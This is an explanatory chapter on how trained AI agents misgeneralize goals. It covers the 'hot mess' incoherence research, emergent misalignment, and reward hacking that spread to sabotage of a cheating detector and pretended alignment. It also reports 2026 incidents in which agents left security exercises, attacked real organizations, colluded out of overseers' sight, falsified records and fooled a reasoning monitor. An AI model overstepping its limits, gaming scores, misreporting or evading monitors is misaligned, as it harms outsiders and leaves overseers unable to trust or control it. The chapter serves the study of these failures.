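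If an agent's choices are consistent, a single score $s$ for each object should predict them:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although training had not required such consistency. Consistent preferences do not make these agents coherent optimizers, since a gull that adds up an egg's size and speckling also has fairly consistent preferences.

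It is harder to predict which cue an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents generally went by shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, and it went by colour more than shape. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

An agent that had learned to value a feature in its first stage of training also kept valuing it after a second stage in which the goal lacked that feature. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned much less about what was new in the second goal. This resembles blocking in rats, which learn little about a light if a tone already predicts the food. Developers who train a system in stages therefore can't assume that the last stage determines what it will pursue.

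### Wrong goals in language models

In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues added examples from other kinds of system. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes one of their agents, which learned to visit spheres in the right order by following a red expert. When a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed the guide, despite signs that it was losing reward. Shah and colleagues also showed the language model Gopher some sums in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it asked a needless question before answering.

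A language model can also learn the position of an answer instead of its content. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training example was accurate, but the models learned to favour the position, and their behaviour also changed on data unlike the training data. Further training without the bias reversed the change, though unevenly.

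Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a model that would fail. They took a small language model and taught it two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The model then behaved roughly like a mixture,

$$\pi = w_{\text{Alice}}\,\pi_{\text{Alice}} + w_{\text{Bob}}\,\pi_{\text{Bob}},$$

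where each $\pi$ gives the probabilities of possible replies and the two weights were both about a half. Next they rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Alice earns this reward and Bob does not, so Alice's weight rose to almost 1. Accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original model's 65. On questions labelled B, it fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

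The model could still answer, but training had selected one set of habits over another, and the selected set included refusing everything labelled B. In another version, the labels were years, and a model trained on questions from 2025 did badly on questions from 2026 and 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these habits themselves, so the experiments show that this failure can happen but not how often ordinary training produces it.

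### The hot mess hypothesis

An agent has to be fairly consistent to pursue even a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google, pointed out that warnings about AI usually assume that a superintelligent system would be extremely consistent. People seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, but he described their behaviour as a "hot mess", irrational and self-undermining, with objectives that change over time. He suggested that more intelligent systems might generally be less coherent.

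His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Some of them listed AI models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people and organizations. One group then ranked the entries by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Within each category, entries that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence.

A reader of Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that an agent can look less coherent while being more goal-directed. A person who wants to be healthy may swim on Monday and refuse cake on Tuesday, which looks less consistent than a thermostat's single behaviour but serves one goal. In a later discussion, another reader accepted that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, but thought orcas would be much safer living near the worm than near humans.

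### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the hypothesis into something they could measure. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of them. Their method gives a model the same task many times and separates its consistent errors from its inconsistent ones:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

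Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of its answers from that average.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Both sets of answers are equally far from the target, but only the first set misses in a consistent direction. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the same split that compares probabilities instead of squared distances.

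The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task, and found that longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally successful. One critic proposed that longer attempts would end in more varied answers regardless of the model, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can.

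Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, they were no more coherent and perhaps less so, though the trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors overall.

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether a network learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it reliably. They wrote a program that searches for the lowest point $b$ of a four-dimensional bowl,

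$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b),$$

where the matrix $A$ makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The program takes short steps downhill, and the networks learned to predict each step. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks grew from about 47,000 weights to 5 million, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The larger ones had learned where to go faster than they had learned to get there reliably. Each network always chose its likeliest next step, so the variance here came from the different starting points and not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

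Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen training goal, and think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention as a result.

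### Criticism of the measure

RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that incoherence measures how a model's errors divide between bias and variance, not how many errors it makes. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would score close to 1 even though it hardly ever failed. RobertM saw no reason to rule out such a model pursuing goals against people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that any goal it pursued without being trained to would at least differ from one run to the next.

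RobertM also noted that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein agreed. So a low incoherence score isn't a sign that a model is a coherent optimizer. If every hatchling on a beach crawled to the same hotel, their incoherence would be 0, but they would still only be following a rule. A high score doesn't rule out a stable goal either, since a thief with the same goal throughout may take jewellery from one house and cash from the next.

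They also disagreed about the effect of model size. RobertM thought that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein answered that greater intelligence went with greater incoherence in two of the three main comparisons. But those two were the survey and the search for the bottom of a bowl, and the results were mixed in the third, which used ordinary language models.

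Another complaint was that the framework ignores deceptive systems. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something its designers did not want. That is true once the system acts on its own goal, but if it behaves well whenever people test it, it produces no errors to divide into bias and variance.

Hägele and colleagues had also argued that only a tiny share of possible systems optimize a fixed goal. RobertM pointed out that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that any such property takes hard work to achieve. Several readers expected developers to do that work in order to build agents that can complete long projects. Sohl-Dickstein answered that developers are trying to reduce errors of every kind, and that this does not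 determine what the remaining errors will look like.

Another of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers, because it can also mean making few errors or staying consistent within one attempt. The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the paper's accompanying blog post, parts of which he now found sloppy.

The measure requires a known target, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. For open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues could measure how much the answers varied but not how far they were from a correct answer. A correct way for an agent to manage a company's accounts for a month would be even harder to specify. The research dates from summer 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models, so these results are weak evidence about how agents fail in late 2026.

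A single incoherence score can also combine failures with different causes. The online essay *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of an earlier instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the risky step. If the agent then behaves well, it had probably lost track of the instruction. If it behaves well only when given an easy way to ask for more information, it had not known enough. The essay predicts that lost instructions explain most of the incoherence, but reports no test of this.

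### When an action cannot be undone

Inconsistent errors are the easiest to remove when a model can try again. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini and found that the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. For example, if a model answers 7 or 13 at random, its variance is 9, and averaging four answers reduces it to 2.25. Averaging does not help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

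An agent that has already deleted a customer's records cannot average that action with the ones it did not take. Small risks also add up over a long task. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying something important, the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 independent actions is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out for the people they affect, either. Suppose the answers 7, 13, 7 and 13 are doses of a drug for four patients who each need 10 milligrams. The average dose is right, but two patients get too little and two get too much.

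Each kind of failure therefore calls for different precautions.

| Failure | How it can harm outsiders | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | Accidents with whatever the agent controls | Limiting what it controls in unfamiliar conditions |
| Skilled pursuit of a wrong goal | The agent works around obstacles, including people | Tests in which the right and wrong goals lead to different actions |
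| Inconsistent action | Damage that is hard to predict or reproduce | Many repeated tests, and a check before any step that is hard to reverse |

A wrong goal is in one way easier to detect than the lack of a consistent goal, because it produces the same failure whenever the situation that reveals it recurs, unless the agent recognizes the test. It is also more dangerous when many copies of a model are running, since they will all pursue the same wrong goal. Copies with no consistent goal are less likely to combine their efforts, but one copy passing a test is weaker evidence of how the next will behave.

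## Trained habits that harm outsiders, from 2025

Most of the trained networks described so far failed at a task and hurt nobody. The coin agent missed its coin, the boat never finished its race, and the gambling models lost imaginary money. Two training studies from 2025 and a series of incidents in 2026 suggest that misfiring networks can also harm outsiders.

### A narrow lesson that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 about programming. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

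It did so only some of the time. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20 per cent of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent of its answers to 48 questions the researchers fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that the choice of questions explains the gap, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate.

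Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models, one on secure code and one on the same flawed code. In the second model's examples, the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting the flaws, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly harmful, so the cause was not fine-tuning in general or the flawed code by itself.

The kind of harm depends on what a model is trained on. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

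In the second study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined reward hacking. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because cheating could pass them. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims, though nobody had rewarded it for either. When the researchers had it work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12 per cent of the time.

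The model lost nothing by cheating, since cheating earned it high scores. Its other misconduct would have harmed the people who used the model or relied on its code.

### Why the wording of the prompt mattered

MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the spread by adding a line to the training prompts saying that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated almost whenever it could, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. It resembles the training of Betley's comparison model, which wrote flawed code because the user had asked for it.

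One explanation is that training on a piece of behaviour also teaches a model what sort of author would produce it. Suppose that an author is either helpful or malicious. After $n$ examples of flawed code,

$$\text{odds of malice} = \text{initial odds} \times \left(\frac{P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{helpful})}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose the initial probability that a code author is malicious is 1 per cent. If a malicious author plants an unrequested flaw half the time and a helpful one makes such a mistake once in a hundred, the probability of malice rises to 34 per cent after one flawed example and 96 per cent after two. If the user asked for the flaw, both authors would supply it about equally often. With equal rates, the probability stays at 1 per cent however many examples there are. The calculation shows how a model could learn different things from identical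 code, although training does not literally carry it out.

Some evidence from inside the networks fits this account. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work that found "misaligned persona" features, patterns of internal activity that predict the broad misbehaviour and can cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that such a pattern exists before the fine-tuning. Keeping the pattern out of the network's activity during training stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced the misbehaviour.

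Despite these results, training may only strengthen whatever parts of the network help with the narrow task, some of which may also affect unrelated behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* considers the question open because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that many of the models that seemed cured by these remedies still misbehaved when a question resembled their training examples.

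| Attempt to prevent the spread | Harmful answers to ordinary questions (%) | Harmful answers with a cue from training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing recipes for poisonous fish dishes (20% of the total) with harmless recipes | 0 | 8.7 (a question about a fishing trip) |
| Mixing insecure code (90% of the total) with ordinary conversations | Under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Training on 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards | Near 0 | 0.4 |
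| Presenting the insecure code as teaching material | Near 0 | 7.1 |

The first three rows are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1, a later model. The teaching cue had almost no effect on GPT-4o.

An inoculation prompt can become a cue for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It then gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the format of the training examples. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this in most versions of the model. But when the same sentence appeared in a test, the rate was close to 100 per cent. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character often triggered the behaviour, much as a red rod triggers pecking in a gull chick.

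A model like this is a bundle of heuristics, one of which is harmful. Its safety therefore depends on the contexts in which it is used, and an ordinary test may include none of the cues that trigger the harmful one. But Dubiński and colleagues also found that the remedies generally reduced the misbehaviour even when the cue was present.

### Agents that left the exercise

The harm in the training studies was confined to the laboratory, but in 2026 several AI companies and testers discovered that their agents had acted against real organizations during security exercises.

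Anthropic has reported on four incidents involving seven runs. In each run, a Claude model had to find a piece of secret information, called a flag, by breaking into a fictional organization's computers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The prompts did not say which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

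| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | How the model described its target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation | Time ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one; deleted a user's account in one run | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access (in the run Anthropic studied most closely) |
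| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organization's system | Part of a replica of the internet | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Changed settings on an outside system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It reached its limit on text |

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July, before the company found the fourth incident. It called the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. The models had written that they were in a simulation, which Anthropic considered arguably reasonable given what they had been led to expect.

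In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation because it now thought it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their self-reports. It reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence and diagnosed two problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other was recklessness, a readiness to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

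### Explaining away the evidence

The best evidence of bias comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident, by itself, to a separate copy of the model. The copies classified 79 per cent as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly treated only about 1 per cent that way and had described most of the rest as part of the simulation.

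Anthropic also paused the record at different points and asked the model whether it might be affecting anything real. Shortly after the model decided to publish the malicious software, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published, it almost never did, although the evidence of danger had grown.

To test for recklessness, Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the system was real. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the system might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of reruns.

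A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task worked better, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 per cent if it had taken three more steps after reading it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69 per cent of reruns. Adding a record that the company had existed for years made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23 per cent, and in most of those cases the model looked at data rather than changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the person running the exercise reduced the rate to zero.

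### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had studied, had stopped on its own. Later reruns made this look more like luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

A low rate over ten actions does not mean that the model would never have stopped. If every further stretch of ten actions brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance, the probability of its stopping within 200 actions would be

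$$1 - 0.945^{20} \approx 0.68.$$

But if the model tends to repeat its earlier decisions, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which possibility is closer to the truth. Even if the model stopped after 200 actions, that might not help an organization it had damaged in the first 20.

The research model stopped much more reliably when Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end an impossible task without a penalty. It gave up in every rerun, soon after discovering that its intended target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during the real incident, but a fault in the set-up prevented it.

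Anthropic compared models on a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent.

An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, so these figures don't estimate how often they would do this in ordinary use. The newer models also did severe harm only after describing the situation as simulated, which this time it was. This makes it hard to tell how much their lower rates reflect better judgement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because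 they recognize tests.

### Incidents at OpenAI and in British tests

In the best-known incident, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

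Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had security tasks that were impossible. They still aimed for a passing score, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although they recognized that this was outside their tasks. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group. The online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* prompted a reader to ask for the name of one agent that had refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

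METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of events, and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records. The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the exact counts.

AISI found similar behaviour when it ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

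### Habit, goal or faulty test

The people who set up the tests bear some responsibility. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Impossible tasks, missing limits and a broken mechanism for giving up made matters worse. AISI told The Record that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled what happened.

A faulty test cannot be the whole explanation, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, and Mythos 5 still exceeded the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. The set-up determined whether an agent could reach outsiders, but agents differed greatly in what they did when they could. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the rate of severe harm ranged from 12 to 82 per cent depending on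 the model.

Some of that difference may come from habits formed in training. Models do much of their training on simulated websites and applications, where a reckless act harms nobody. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. The excuse was correct in training, just as crawling towards the brighter horizon is correct for turtle hatchlings on a dark beach. But the same inference led the model to harm people on the real internet.

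This account fits Mythos 5 well, but Anthropic could not identify a single cause in the training, and such episodes became less common as training went on, which one would not expect if training had rewarded them. The account fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model wrote that its target was real. If it had a habit, it was to treat anything it could reach as part of the exercise.

The agents can also look like planners that pursued a goal too hard. Mythos 5 spent hundreds of steps on obstacles that any sensible person would have taken as a sign to stop, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. OpenAI's agents are stronger evidence of planning, because they divided up the work and kept aiming for a passing score through many changes of plan. Reward hacking may encourage this kind of pursuit. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat more readily, and it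 attacked an imitation of Hugging Face in 38 per cent of simulated runs, which none of the company's production models did.

But a system whose overriding goal was to capture a flag would not give up when somebody offered it a way out, or forget a restriction within three steps. Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents of any goal beyond the assigned task, of cooperation between agents, or of attempts to hide evidence. OpenAI's agents did cooperate, and METR found that they had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it checked. The most likely explanation for Anthropic's incidents is therefore a persistent habit that a faulty test exposed to the real world. The OpenAI incident looks more like agents pursuing a goal, though the goal was still a score.

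Anthropic's conclusions about its own models also need outside confirmation. The company has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to records and staff for an investigation of the four incidents.

Training can evidently reduce the problem. Anthropic had dropped some of Mythos 5's training exercises that rewarded accepting failure, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls dropping them a mistake. The finished model averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning. A version trained on a wider range of such exercises averaged 2.8.

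### Which routes to harm fit

The attack by OpenAI's agents best fits one of the five routes by which animal and human misfires harm outsiders: planning to satisfy a craving. This comparison assumes that a strong tendency to finish the task or pass the test can stand in for a craving. The agents harmed an outsider only as a means to an end, as people do when they steal to buy heroin. They differ from heroin users in that, as far as anyone knows, they had no need that the attack would have relieved.

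The comparison with a drive aimed at others also fits quite literally, because the exercises asked the agents to attack something. The attacks were the intended behaviour with the wrong victim, as when young elephants in musth killed rhinos. The instruction to attack limits how far the incidents generalize to other kinds of work. But Anthropic also tested its models on ordinary programming tasks that they could complete only by leaving a restricted environment, and Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59 per cent of runs.

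Some of the harm was a side effect. Mythos 5 did not target the 15 systems that ran its software, and it had no information about the security company when it published the software. Neglect of dependents has no counterpart here, because none of the agents had anyone in its care.

Every incident involved the loss of a natural check, because the same behaviour would have been harmless if the model had been isolated from the internet. Monitoring could also have failed. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of what Mythos 5 did, because the model's claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

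Betley's and MacDiarmid's results fit none of the five routes. A model that learned to write insecure code also began to give dangerous medical advice, whereas a gull that learns to retrieve wooden eggs does not start attacking its neighbours as a result. In a trained network, a harmless-looking habit in one area can therefore signal harmful behaviour in another, which makes it harder to predict which outsiders will be harmed.

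The agents also did not suffer in a way that would have made them stop, as a quoll does after eating a toad. Mythos 5 was not harmed by breaking into a stranger's database. The victims did not provide the missing feedback either. When Anthropic contacted the organizations involved in the first three incidents, neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion.
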